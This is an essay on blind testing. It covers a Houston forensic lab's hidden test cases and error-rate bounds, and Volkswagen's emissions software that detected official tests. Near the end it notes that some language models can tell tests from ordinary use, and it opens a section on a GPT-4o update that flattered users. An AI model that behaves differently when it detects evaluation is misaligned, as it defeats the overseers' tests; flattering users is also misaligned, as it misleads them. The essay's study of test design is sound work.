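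Analysts seem to have waited until they were almost sure before reporting a suspected test case. Thompson and Cásarez say that in about four years Stout gave out roughly a dozen cards and collected a couple of dollars. If a one-in-eleven chance of being right had been enough to make reporting worthwhile, there should have been many more wrong guesses. Analysts may have had hunches that they never reported, and even a hunch can make someone take more care. A dozen cards also seems too few for 51 discoveries, unless an analyst who exposed several related cases got only one card.

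Someone who guesses that every case is a test will find all the tests, so the number of tests found means little without the number of real cases mistaken for tests. The same applies when measuring how well a language model recognises tests.

The bet has a drawback: it made analysts very alert to the programme. A laboratory that never mentioned blind cases might have a lower discovery rate, but it would have no good way to measure it. The bet also helped win over the staff. The laboratory told analysts about the programme in advance and ran a blind tasting of chocolate chip cookies to put them at ease. Managers report little resistance, although some scholars had predicted that analysts would resent the deception. Managers also say that analysts like being able to cite their blind results in court.

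### What it costs

Supplies for the blind cases cost about $30,000 in 2018, slightly more than the $28,000 the laboratory spent on open tests from outside vendors. Toxicology accounted for 96% of the $30,000. The first 400 tubes of blood had cost about $16,000, or $40 each. Supplies for the other types of evidence were nearly free because the staff provided fingerprints and saliva and the police provided drugs and guns.

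Labour is the larger cost, but the laboratory has not put a price on it. Five people in the Quality Division worked on the programme alongside their other duties, though one did most of it. Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Making the evidence would take only a small part of their time, and the rest would go to submitting cases, tracking them and grading the results. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) papers for March include minutes from the programme's tenth anniversary in September 2025, which give totals of 4,078 blind cases and roughly 5,000 hours spent creating evidence. That is about an hour and a quarter per case, or a quarter of one full-time job over the ten years.

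### The programme since 2018

The programme is still running, but on a smaller scale than in 2018. The Quality Division submitted 350 blind cases in 2024. A chart in the January *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) papers appears to show 362 submitted in 2025, against a goal of 348, with blind verifications included in both figures. According to the May *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) papers, the monthly goal had fallen from 71 in 2018 to 28. The goal for toxicology had hardly changed, at 12, but the goal for seized drugs had fallen from 30 to 7. Fingerprint comparison, which used to get ten a month, no longer had a monthly goal except for blind verifications.

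The blind share of the casework has probably fallen well below 5%. For 28 cases a month to be 5%, the laboratory would have to complete fewer than 7,000 cases a year. It handles more than 30,000 requests a year, and 28 a month is about 1% of that. The comparison is inexact, because one case can involve several requests and some requests are for work that the programme does not cover.

Backlogs are another problem because blind cases wait in the same queue as real ones. In 2025 the firearms section seems to have received 12 blind cases and completed one. Toxicology took an average of about 30 days to test blood for alcohol and about 280 days to test it for other drugs. A blind drug case submitted in January would typically produce a result in October, after the laboratory had reported months of real cases. In March and April 2026, analysts completed 35 blind cases for alcohol but only one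 for other drugs in blood.

The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Quality Manual* (December 2025) defines blind quality controls as mock cases that evaluate the whole management system, supplement proficiency tests and strengthen analysts' testimony. The manual does not list measuring error rates as a purpose, though the laboratory described this as a goal in 2019.

### Why few laboratories have copied it

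In 2016, the Houston Forensic Science Center added DNA and fingerprints to its blind testing programme, which then covered six disciplines. That breadth was unusual, although a minority of American crime laboratories already used some blind tests. The center therefore exaggerated when it said that analysts in every American crime laboratory knew when they were taking a proficiency test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

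Much of the Houston method depends on local conditions. Ray Wickenheiser, then president of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors, said that "in an ideal world, all crime labs would be able to do this." Unlike Allegheny County's laboratory, Houston's works mainly for one police department, which gives it case numbers, officers' names, unwanted drugs and guns, and access to records. Smaller laboratories often have no separate quality division to prepare the test cases, and many have no case managers to act as go-betweens for analysts and detectives. Some directors also fear that their staff would see blind tests as a threat.

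Accreditation bodies require only ordinary proficiency tests, so blind testing is voluntary. Thompson and Cásarez want accreditation to include it, and suggest that laboratories exchange samples to share the cost. Houston gave blood tubes to several other laboratories for pilot studies in 2018. In 2023, Neuman's *Blind Testing and Blind Verification in Firearms* offered a workshop for laboratories wanting to start their own programmes.

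The Colorado Bureau of Investigation runs that state's forensic laboratories. Allegations of data manipulation at the Bureau led its representatives to visit Houston in early 2025 to learn about the blind programme. Colorado's Department of Public Safety also hired the consultancy Forward Resolutions (2025) to assess the laboratories' organisation.

The chance of catching an analyst who invents results depends on how many blind cases each analyst gets. If a DNA analyst gets three blind cases a year and invents results in one case out of ten, the chance of doing so in at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. For an analyst who invents results half the time, it is 88%. Even when an analyst invents the result of a blind case, the laboratory won't detect it if the result happens to be right. The laboratory is also unlikely to catch an analyst who falsely reports finding too little DNA,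 because a sample that someone has merely touched may really contain too little.

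## What the Houston results show about error rates

By the end of 2018, analysts at the Houston Forensic Science Center had completed 901 blind cases, and Hundl and colleagues report that all of them were satisfactory. The apparent error rate is zero, but how close the actual rate is to zero depends on how many of the cases count, how the laboratory divided them among its sections, and what it means by "satisfactory".

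### What 901 satisfactory cases support

Analysts recognised 51 of the cases as tests and may have taken extra care over them. Another 40 were the blind verifications that firearms examiners knew about, and some of that evidence may have come from real cases, which have no known answer. Excluding both groups leaves 810 cases with no errors. The 3/n rule then gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.37% on the error rate.

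That bound holds only for this mix of cases, and 621 of the 810 came from toxicology and seized drugs. The evidence for each of the other sections is much weaker.

| Section | Completed cases that analysts did not recognise | Upper bound on the rate of unsatisfactory cases |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 368 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 253 | 1.2% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 106 | 2.8% |
| Fingerprint processing | 31 | 9% |
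| Firearms | 22 | 13% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 17% |
| Phones, computers, audio and video | 14 | 19% |
| All sections | 810 | 0.37% |

Firearms examiners completed 25 blind cases. Even if all 25 count, the upper bound on their error rate is 11%. Examiners who got one case in ten wrong would still have a 7% chance of making no errors in 25 cases. The pooled figure of 0.37% is based mostly on blood and drug tests, so quoting it in a shooting trial would be misleading.

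"Satisfactory" also means different things in different sections of the laboratory. A fingerprint comparison can pass even if the database search doesn't return the right person, and a firearms case can pass even if the examiner answers "inconclusive" about two bullets from the same gun. The 0.37% is therefore an upper limit on how often the laboratory did work that it considers poor, and it could fail to reach the correct answer much more often than that.

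Some results surprised the Quality Division. One analyst reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and the division concluded that it had contaminated the sample during preparation. Another analyst found no PCP on a cigarette that had been dipped in it, apparently because the purchased PCP was too weak to detect. Hundl and colleagues blame the preparation in both cases, and they are probably right, since a supervisor reanalysed the PCP samples. But the laboratory was judging its own work, and it did so after seeing the results. Counting both as errors would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 0.37% to about 0.78%.

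Two other cases passed even though a real customer would have received incomplete results. In one, an analyst copied text messages from a phone by hand and captured only some of them. The laboratory, which had completed only ten blind cases of this kind, rewrote its instructions for manual copying. In the other, the paperwork for a drug sample included a request for fingerprint work on the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both missed the ticked box, and the drug analysis went ahead, which made the fingerprint work impossible. The laboratory has since added a third check, by the technicians who deliver the evidence. An open test would probably have missed the second fault, because it doesn't come with a police form requesting work from two sections.

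### Blood alcohol

Toxicology has the best evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 blind cases from September 2015 to July 2018. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 alcohol-free samples, so the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 3.3%. They found alcohol in all of the other 228, which puts the upper bound on the false negative rate at 1.3%.

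The readings are more informative than the pass marks. The average reading was below the target at all five concentrations, by between 0.4% and 6.3%. These gaps were all within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%. The largest was at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for driving in Texas. Readings at that concentration ranged from 0.073 to 0.078, so if the vendor's targets are right, a driver exactly at the limit would have tested below it. The 0.073 reading was almost 9% below the target, about as far off as the laboratory's pass rule permits. The study found no significant differences between the eight analysts, three instruments or two pipettes.

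Measurements like these can reveal a change much sooner than passes and failures can. Readings for the 0.15 target ranged from 0.140 to 0.148, which suggests a typical scatter of roughly 1.5%. Suppose an instrument's readings shift by 2%. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as before, the number of blind cases needed is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 1.5 / 2]² ≈ 4

Most of the shifted readings would still be inside the 9% band, so the pass rate would hardly change. A tester who can score answers on a scale, and knows how much the scores normally vary, needs far fewer cases to detect the shift than one who only marks answers right or wrong.

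### Fingerprints

The fingerprint results show how much an examiner's accuracy can differ from that of the whole service. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) studied 376 prints from 144 blind cases in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*. Examiners never identified the wrong person, and when the database search returned the right candidate, they overlooked that person only twice.

The examiners reported no match for 41% of the prints, although the person who left each one was in the database. Almost all of these misses, around 150, happened because the computer did not list the right person as a candidate. It included the right person in its top ten results only 41.7% of the time, while the researchers had expected 53.4% from prints of that quality. The examiners did well, but the laboratory's failure to identify the person matters more to a crime victim.

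The misses also test for false positives. In those roughly 150 searches, the examiner saw only prints from the wrong people, some of them presumably similar, and rejected them all. By the 3/n rule, the false positive rate in that situation is below about 2%. It could be higher in real murder cases, because examiners search larger databases for those, which are more likely to contain a close lookalike.

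Gardner and colleagues also ran the prints through LQMetrics, a program that scores print image quality from 0 to 100. They called prints above 65 "Good", those from 45 to 65 "Bad" and those below 45 "Ugly". Good prints were more than twice as likely as Ugly ones to lead to a correct conclusion, and Ugly prints were 4.7 times as likely as Good ones to lead to an incorrect conclusion.

Scores like these offer a way round the problem that someone has to invent the test cases. If a laboratory scores its real prints too, it can work out the miss rate in each quality group from the blind cases and then weight the groups by their share of real work:

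expected miss rate = (share Good × miss rate for Good) + (share Bad × miss rate for Bad) + (share Ugly × miss rate for Ugly)

The blind prints then don't need the same mix of quality as real ones, but the correction works only for differences the program measures.

### Firearms

*Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 cases that 11 examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. An examiner uses a microscope to compare the marks that firing left on two bullets or two cartridge cases. Some marks, called class characteristics, are common to every gun of the same design, such as those that show the number of grooves in the barrel. Others, called individual characteristics, are supposed to be unique to one gun. The examiner reports an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result.

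The examiners reached 570 conclusions. The paper leaves out 12 of these because the laboratory could no longer tell which gun the bullets had come from. Either staff had not marked the bullets with an ultraviolet pen or the mark had rubbed off. Another 29 concerned fragments and other items that examiners correctly set aside as unusable. The remaining 529 comparisons had a definite right answer.

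| Items compared | Comparisons | Right answer | Inconclusive | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 194 | 184 | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Bullets, same gun | 192 | 83 | 109 (57%) | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 71 | 24 | 47 (66%) | 0 |
| Bullets, different guns | 72 | 13 | 59 (82%) | 0 |
| Total | 529 | 304 | 225 (42.5%) | 0 |

Examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations. But they answered "inconclusive" in 119 of the 386 same-gun comparisons (31%) and in 106 of the 143 different-gun comparisons (74%). The paper's overall inconclusive rate is 40.3% because its denominator of 558 includes the 29 unusable items.

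The examiners were far better at recognising a match than at ruling one out. All 13 bullet eliminations relied on class characteristics, so the examiners never distinguished between bullets from two guns that leave the same class characteristics.

### Whether an inconclusive answer is an error

*Blind testing in firearms* argues that an inconclusive result is not an error. Some bullets are too damaged to carry enough detail, and an examiner who had to choose between identification and elimination would sometimes choose wrongly. The paper compares an inconclusive result to the detection limit of a toxicology instrument. The managers also deliberately picked hard evidence, including four cases with Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, so the inconclusive rate in ordinary casework may well be lower.

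On the other hand, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" cannot make a false identification, so a clean record may reflect caution more than skill. The paper never states the false positive and false negative rates that courts usually ask for, and readers have to work them out from its tables. The result depends heavily on what happens to the inconclusive answers:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False identifications, different guns | False eliminations, same gun |
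|---|---|---|
| Included in the total as acceptable | 0 of 143 (upper bound 2.1%) | 0 of 386 (upper bound 0.8%) |
| Left out | 0 of 37 (upper bound 7.8%) | 0 of 267 (upper bound 1.1%) |
| Counted as errors | 106 of 143 (74%) | 119 of 386 (31%) |

The bottom row counts an inconclusive answer as if it were a false match, which is unfair to an examiner who honestly reports that a bullet is too damaged to compare. The top row gives examiners credit for inconclusive answers. The middle row is the most relevant to a defendant whose examiner has declared a match, but it contains only 37 different-gun comparisons.

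A better rule would count an inconclusive answer as an error only if the evidence was detailed enough for a definite one. Somebody would have to decide that and write it down before submitting the case. The section's managers usually had an idea of what the examiner would conclude, but according to the paper, they did not record it consistently.

In Houston, a manager both makes the firearms cases and reviews the results. In one case, the first examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive, while the second correctly said they came from the same gun. After a discussion, the two settled on inconclusive. The manager looked at the bullets, found them stretched and distorted, and judged the answer appropriate. That may be a reasonable verdict on the bullets, but the laboratory passed the test after dropping a correct answer. The pass would have been more convincing if it had come from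 an outside grader with a list of expected answers.

Inconclusive answers were 2.4 times as common when the guns were different as when they were the same, and about 13 times as common for cartridge cases alone. A jury that ignores an "inconclusive" answer may therefore be ignoring evidence that favours the defendant. The exact ratios are uncertain because they come from so few cases.

### Many comparisons from few cases

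The upper bounds for the firearms comparisons are probably too low, because the comparisons were not independent. Nine cartridge cases can form 36 pairs, so misreading one item could cause errors in several comparisons. Two of the 11 examiners accounted for 136 of the 225 inconclusive answers, though they were the primary examiners in only 11 of the 51 cases. One of them had two cases, but these produced 62 comparisons, nearly all of bullets, and 50 were inconclusive. The paper attributes such differences to the evidence each examiner received. If so, the overall inconclusive rate depends a good deal on a few difficult bullet cases.

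Counting each case as a single result avoids the problem but leaves only 51 results, which gives an upper bound of 5.7% on the error rate. The paper's finding that harder comparisons produced no more inconclusive answers is also difficult to interpret. The paper counts 278 comparisons as involving two guns of the same class, but that is almost twice the number of different-gun pairs, so many of the 278 must have been same-gun pairs from cases that used two guns.

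The results also apply to pairs of examiners, because a second examiner checks every comparison and the laboratory grades the answer they agree on. Normally the second examiner can see the first one's conclusions. The paper records only one disagreement between the two examiners in the blind cases after the laboratory introduced a policy on such disputes in 2018. In the 40 blind verifications, where the second examiner could not see the first one's conclusions, eight led to a discussion because the two disagreed. The comparison is rough because the cases and periods differ, but it suggests that the usual check is less independent than it looks. In April 2025, the Texas Forensic Science Commission adopted a blind verification policy for firearms examination.

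### Error rates for the courts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed a technique's known or potential error rate among the factors for federal judges to consider when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. Most forensic methods have no trustworthy error rate, and blind testing could supply one.

Open studies, the alternative to blind testing, have serious problems. A review by statisticians, *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), concluded that every such study it found was invalid and that firearms examiners' error rates remain unknown. One objection is that the participants are volunteers who know they are in a study. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, which reports a large open study, acknowledges both points but argues that there is no empirical basis for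 assuming that volunteers do better. Blind cases avoid this dispute. They also count mistakes in handling the evidence, which matter to a defendant as much as mistakes in examining it.

For blood alcohol testing, the Houston laboratory can already provide the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*. An analyst can testify that the laboratory's false positive rate on blind samples is below 3.3%, and this bound will fall as the laboratory tests more blind samples.

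The firearms section is far from that point. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* cites PCAST's figures for an open study of cartridge cases, in which examiners made about one false identification for every 66 definite answers about different guns. If Houston's examiners had the same error rate, they would still have a 57% chance of making no false identifications in 37 definite answers. The blind results therefore cannot show whether Houston's examiners are more or less accurate than those in the open study. Showing that their rate is below 1% would take about 300 definite answers, or some 45 years at the study's pace, even if every comparison were independent. In spring 2026, the Houston Forensic Science Center still aimed to submit only one blind firearms case a month. Twenty laboratories working at the study's pace could collect 300 answers in a little over two years.

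The blind data may be more useful for showing how examiners behave when they don't know they are being tested. In the open study, examiners answered "inconclusive" to just over a third of the different-gun comparisons, compared with two thirds for cartridge cases in Houston. Examiners may be more willing to commit to an answer in a study than in a real case, but Houston's evidence was also deliberately hard, and these totals can't separate the two explanations. According to Undark (2026), the Houston data attracted little attention in 2022. In 2025, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, working with Stout and others, reignited the debate over open firearms studies with a paper on the Hawthorne effect in such studies.

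PCAST distinguished between whether a method works at all and whether a particular examiner applies it reliably. One laboratory's blind cases mainly test the second, so even a well-estimated local error rate would answer only part of the question. A judge also needs a rate for evidence like that in the case. Houston's results for bullets and cartridge cases differ too much for an average to represent either, but separate rates would each be based on even fewer cases.

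### The dismissed DNA analyst

Not all of the laboratory's failures appear in its blind results. In January 2018, while the 901 cases were still under way, the laboratory dismissed an employee who had shredded original notes from a homicide scene (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2018). A colleague had noticed and told a supervisor. A blind case compares the reported answer with the known one, so it would not normally reveal missing notes.

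A more damaging failure became public in April 2024. The district attorney's office sent notices to defence lawyers in 392 pending cases because the laboratory had dismissed a DNA analyst who had worked on them. Prosecutors use such notices to disclose information that might help the defence. The analyst had also worked on 170 cases that had already closed.

*Murder of Migos rapper Takeoff at Houston bowling alley among nearly 400* (2024), from the local television station KPRC 2, describes the notice in one of the cases. In April 2023 the analyst noticed an unexpected DNA result, and two samples may have been switched. On 5 March 2024 a colleague found that the analyst had processed the wrong sample in a proficiency test after failing to check it properly. The laboratory dismissed her 20 days later and told KHOU 11 that the test errors were part of the reason. It told ABC13 that it had found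 no sign of technical errors in her casework.

None of these reports specifies whether the tests were open or blind. The laboratory usually calls its hidden cases "blind quality controls" and its announced ones "proficiency tests", so an open test may well have exposed her. If so, open tests can catch careless handling as well as poor analysis, which is a point in their favour.

Blind cases could have caught the same mistake, since a switched sample produces the wrong person's DNA profile and the Quality Division knows whose profile to expect. But with few blind cases, an occasional switch could easily go undetected. Suppose an analyst switches samples in one case out of 100 and gets three blind cases a year. Over five years, the chance that she switches samples in at least one of the 15 blind cases is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. If she switches them in one case out of 20, the chance is 54%.

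### The faulty DNA kits

The programme helped find a fault in DNA kits made by the German company Qiagen. Laboratories use the kits to extract DNA from blood, semen and other traces. Some kits recovered too little DNA or none, apparently because one of the chemicals had the wrong pH. A laboratory could report that a sample held no usable DNA when it did, and miss a suspect or fail to clear one.

The problem appeared at Signature Science, an outside laboratory that handled some of Houston's casework. Houston's reviewers look for "unintuitive" results, which don't fit the evidence. *Faulty tests spur questions about DNA findings in criminal cases in Texas* (Flahive, 2025) reports that these rose from about two to 45, or 14% of the samples, between June and August 2024. A chart in the Houston Forensic Science Center's board papers for May 2025 appears to show six failed blind samples with the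 lot of kits in use at the time, and at most one with each of the five earlier lots.

The results from real cases and blind samples complemented each other. A real swab may yield no DNA because there was none on it, so dozens of odd results could mean a run of poor evidence. The Quality Division had put DNA on the blind samples itself, so their failures made that explanation less likely, although six failures alone might have looked like bad luck. Signature Science retested 87 of Houston's blind cases as part of a wider investigation, which found nothing wrong with its staff or instruments and suggested that the kits were at fault.

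Detection was slow, however. Signature Science told clients that faulty lots might have affected samples it processed as late as February 2025, eight months after the problem began. Texas laboratories expected to review more than 1,000 criminal cases. Qiagen said that it had received fewer than ten complaints nationwide and that the kits had passed its quality checks.

Those checks may have been too easy. According to Houston, Qiagen tested 36 cartridges from each lot, when it should have tested 235. The lots averaged 83,000 cartridges. By the 3/n rule, 36 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%, and 235 tests with a rate of up to about 1.3%. But if 14% of the cartridges would have failed Qiagen's test, testing 36 would almost certainly have found at least one, since the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.86³⁶, or 0.4%. Either the bad cartridges were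 concentrated in part of the lot, or the test samples contained so much DNA that even a bad cartridge recovered enough to pass. Houston has since begun checking new kits with a sample diluted 75 times.

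## Volkswagen's engines, which behaved differently under test

The faulty Qiagen kits passed their manufacturer's checks and then failed in use, apparently by accident. Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars that passed emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road. From the 2009 model year, its American diesels had software that detected the official test and reduced the cars' pollution while the test lasted. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felony counts and agreed to pay $2.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

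### A test that anyone could look up

To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer must submit results from a standard laboratory test. The car's driving wheels rest on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets them turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a set pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main pattern, FTP-75, imitates a city journey with frequent stops. According to *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, it lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour.

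Regulators publish the test's speed pattern so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. But an engineer who knows how fast the car will go at each second can write software to look for that pattern. Other signs of a test are a room-temperature laboratory and a steering wheel that nobody turns. Announced proficiency tests share both the advantage of a published pattern and its weakness.

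General Motors exploited the difference between test and road conditions before Volkswagen did. From 1991 to 1995, it sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This stopped the engines from stalling but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Regulators missed the excess emissions because they ran the standard test with the air conditioning off.

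The United States also tested cars already in use, but these tests would not have exposed Volkswagen. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) explains that cars driven at least 50,000 miles were tested on the dynamometer again. Car makers, unlike lorry makers, did not have to show that their engines met limits on the road.

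### How the software detected the test

A car's engine control unit is a computer that reads sensors and adjusts the engine, including the fuel injection. Bosch made the unit in Volkswagen's diesels and wrote its software, and Volkswagen chose the settings. Contag and colleagues worked out how the unit operated from its software and Bosch documents that circulate among people who modify cars.

When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If these were within wide limits, it put the car in test mode. It then compared the distance travelled, d, with the time elapsed, t. For each official test it stored a lower and an upper curve, and a journey still fitted that test as long as

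d_lower(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ d_upper(t)

The software switched to road mode once the journey had gone outside the curves for every stored test. Versions from 2005 and 2006 had no such curves, but one from May 2007 had five pairs and versions from 2009 had seven. A few simpler conditions, such as a count of engine revolutions, could also end test mode.

The software treated each journey as a test until something ruled that out. Failing to detect a test could have exposed the company, while mistaking ordinary driving for a test only made the car run cleanly for a while.

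In about 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice, the company's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and used the angle of the steering wheel to help detect a test. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

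The company had commercial reasons for not running the cars cleanly all the time. Sending more exhaust gas back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. The larger 3.0-litre engines injected a urea solution into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using less of it on the road meant a smaller tank, more boot space and fewer services.

On the official test, the software's discovery rate must have been close to 100%, so repeating the test would not have helped.

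### What West Virginia University measured

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. European researchers had already found diesels emitting four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on certain routes. The plea agreement later confirmed that two of the three cars were Volkswagen diesels with the 2.0-litre engine. These are Vehicles A and B in the university's report. Vehicle C had a 3.0-litre engine from another manufacturer.

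Two of the cars came from rental agencies and one from a private owner. The researchers checked all three for fault codes and found none. They then drove the cars on five routes in California, including a motorway, city streets and a mountain road. They also took Vehicle B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres.

Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system. A probe drew gas from the exhaust to an analyser, and a meter measured the exhaust flow. Multiplying the concentration of nitrogen oxides by the flow gives the mass emitted each second. Dividing the total mass by the distance driven gives the emissions per kilometre, and the limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

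| Vehicle | Method of removing nitrogen oxides | Laboratory result, as a multiple of the limit | Road results, as multiples of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores them | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C (another manufacturer) | Urea injection | Not measured | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road |

The laboratory results for Vehicles A and B come from the California Air Resources Board, which ran the FTP-75 test on both. Vehicle A emitted about 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, and Vehicle B about 13 to 54 times as much. Thompson and colleagues' highest single result for Vehicle A is 1.72 grams per kilometre, from a San Diego drive during which the soot filter was cleaning itself. That is 40 times the limit and may be the source of the EPA's figure.

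The researchers checked the portable equipment by running it on the dynamometer alongside the laboratory's own instruments. It measured 0.015 grams per kilometre for Vehicle B, and the laboratory instruments measured 0.018, a difference far too small to explain a road result of 0.2 or more. The road tests should have been easier in one respect, because the engines were already warm, whereas the laboratory test includes a cold start. Vehicle B's laboratory emissions fell by 92% between the cold-start phase and the next.

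### Why the gap did not prove cheating

The researchers had shown that the cars polluted much more on the road, but not why. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalizing from three cars.

Emissions could have been higher on the road than in the laboratory for innocent reasons. Real roads have hills, and emissions were highest on the mountain road. On flat stretches of the Seattle trip, with cruise control set to about 120 kilometres an hour, Vehicle B met the limit. Urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is cool, as it is in slow traffic. The laboratory tests also simulated a weight about 8% lower than the cars' weight on the road. Soot-filter cleaning raised Vehicle A's nitrogen oxide emissions by between 19% and 97%, but even a doubling is far too small to explain emissions 15 to 35 times the limit.

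American rules define a defeat device as a feature that makes emissions controls less effective in normal driving, with exceptions for starting the engine and for preventing damage or accidents. A manufacturer could therefore admit that its cars polluted more on the road than in the test and still argue that they were legal. After the Volkswagen scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested many diesel models on the road. Most exceeded the limits they had met in the laboratory, but according to the University of Michigan, carmakers claimed their devices were exempt.

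Establishing the cause took another year and a half. The California regulator, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The company formed a task force to answer them, but its supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and offered technical explanations and repairs instead. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars by 18 September 2015, when the agency issued a notice of violation.

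The evidence of intent came from the plea agreement, which describes a meeting in about November 2006 at which engineers explained the defeat device to a supervisor. He told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. Contag and colleagues later found independent evidence by examining 926 versions of the software. They found a possible defeat device of the Volkswagen type in 406, and in 247 of these they confirmed that test mode changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas.

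### Comparing the same car in two settings

If the same car gives very different results on the road and in a test it could detect, its behaviour depends on something that differs between the two settings. A tester can establish this without access to the software and without knowing the trigger. Unlike a blind drug sample, an ordinary drive does not need a known right answer, because the analyser measures the pollution directly.

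The West Virginia study helped to narrow down the causes because it included Vehicle C, which mostly met the limit on the same kinds of route. American city and motorway driving therefore did not by itself prevent a diesel from running cleanly. The difference was large enough to show up in two or three laboratory runs and a few drives.

To find the trigger, a tester can change one thing at a time. Driving the official speed pattern on a flat road would keep the speeds the same but remove the dynamometer. Turning the steering wheel during a laboratory test would keep the dynamometer and change only the steering. If emissions then jumped, hills and traffic could not be the cause.

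Exposing some triggers takes a different kind of change to the test. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X, a diesel with the same type of Bosch control unit, had separate settings that Bosch's documents labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". After 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes, the car cleared its nitrogen oxide trap less often. The software relied on official tests being short and did not look for any speed pattern. A week before a German environmental group accused Fiat Chrysler of exceeding the limits, the company had said that its diesels could not detect a laboratory test. A timer is consistent with that statement in a narrow sense, but Contag and colleagues considered it a defeat device in effect. A longer test could have exposed the timer, but their program for finding Volkswagen's curves could not.

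The method fails if the product also recognises the second setting as a test. This is a real possibility with language models, some of which can tell tests from ordinary use. A car that stayed in test mode whenever it carried portable equipment would appear to meet emissions limits both in the laboratory and on the road. The comparison can also miss a trigger that occurs in neither setting.

### What regulators changed

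A week after the notice of violation, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that its own testing would now include evaluations designed to find defeat devices. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reproduces the announcement. Such evaluations work best if manufacturers cannot predict them, because the software could recognize a second published speed pattern by storing another pair of curves.

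On-road testing also became part of the follow-up in America. EPA's *Other Documents and Reports* lists Volkswagen's reports of tests with portable equipment for 2017 and 2018. West Virginia University again compared road and laboratory results, this time for five Fiat Chrysler diesels, all Jeep Grand Cherokees or Ram 1500 pickups (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*).

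Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already considering making the approval test less predictable, either by generating a random speed pattern for each laboratory test or by measuring cars' emissions on the road. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, using data mostly from members of the group preparing the road test. The EU made on-road testing a condition of approval for new car models in September 2017. Its 2018 type-approval regulation also requires member states to check cars already on the market and allows the Commission to run its own tests.

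Only road measurements can show whether such rules reduce real pollution. The European researchers whose work prompted the West Virginia study had found that when regulators repeatedly tightened the laboratory limit, emissions on the road did not fall by the same amount.

Manufacturers can also adapt to new tests. Software for the Volkswagen Passat from December 2014 matched more test patterns than any other version that Contag and colleagues examined. These patterns included the WLTP, a newer laboratory test that the EU had not yet adopted. Volkswagen may have been preparing for it, but some of the stored curves were so far apart that a pattern could have matched by accident. Software released as late as October 2016, a year after the notice of violation, still contained curves of this kind, though their presence does not show that they still affected the engine.

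A road test for approval is harder for a car to recognise than a fixed speed pattern, but it is still an open test. The manufacturer knows it is coming, the equipment adds weight and attaches to the exhaust pipe, and the rules limit the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that count. A manufacturer could design a car to be clean within those limits and dirtier outside them. Renting cars that customers have already driven, as the West Virginia researchers did, at least prevents the manufacturer from preparing a special one.

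## Faults in deployed models that their makers' tests missed

Some AI models have passed their makers' tests and then worked badly for users, though nobody intended it. Sometimes the fault is in the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its answers. Every copy of the model then has the fault, so a tester can find it on any machine that runs the model. Other times the fault is in the serving system, the computers and software that carry requests to the model and turn its output into text. A tester can find that kind of fault only by sending requests through the faulty part.

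### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

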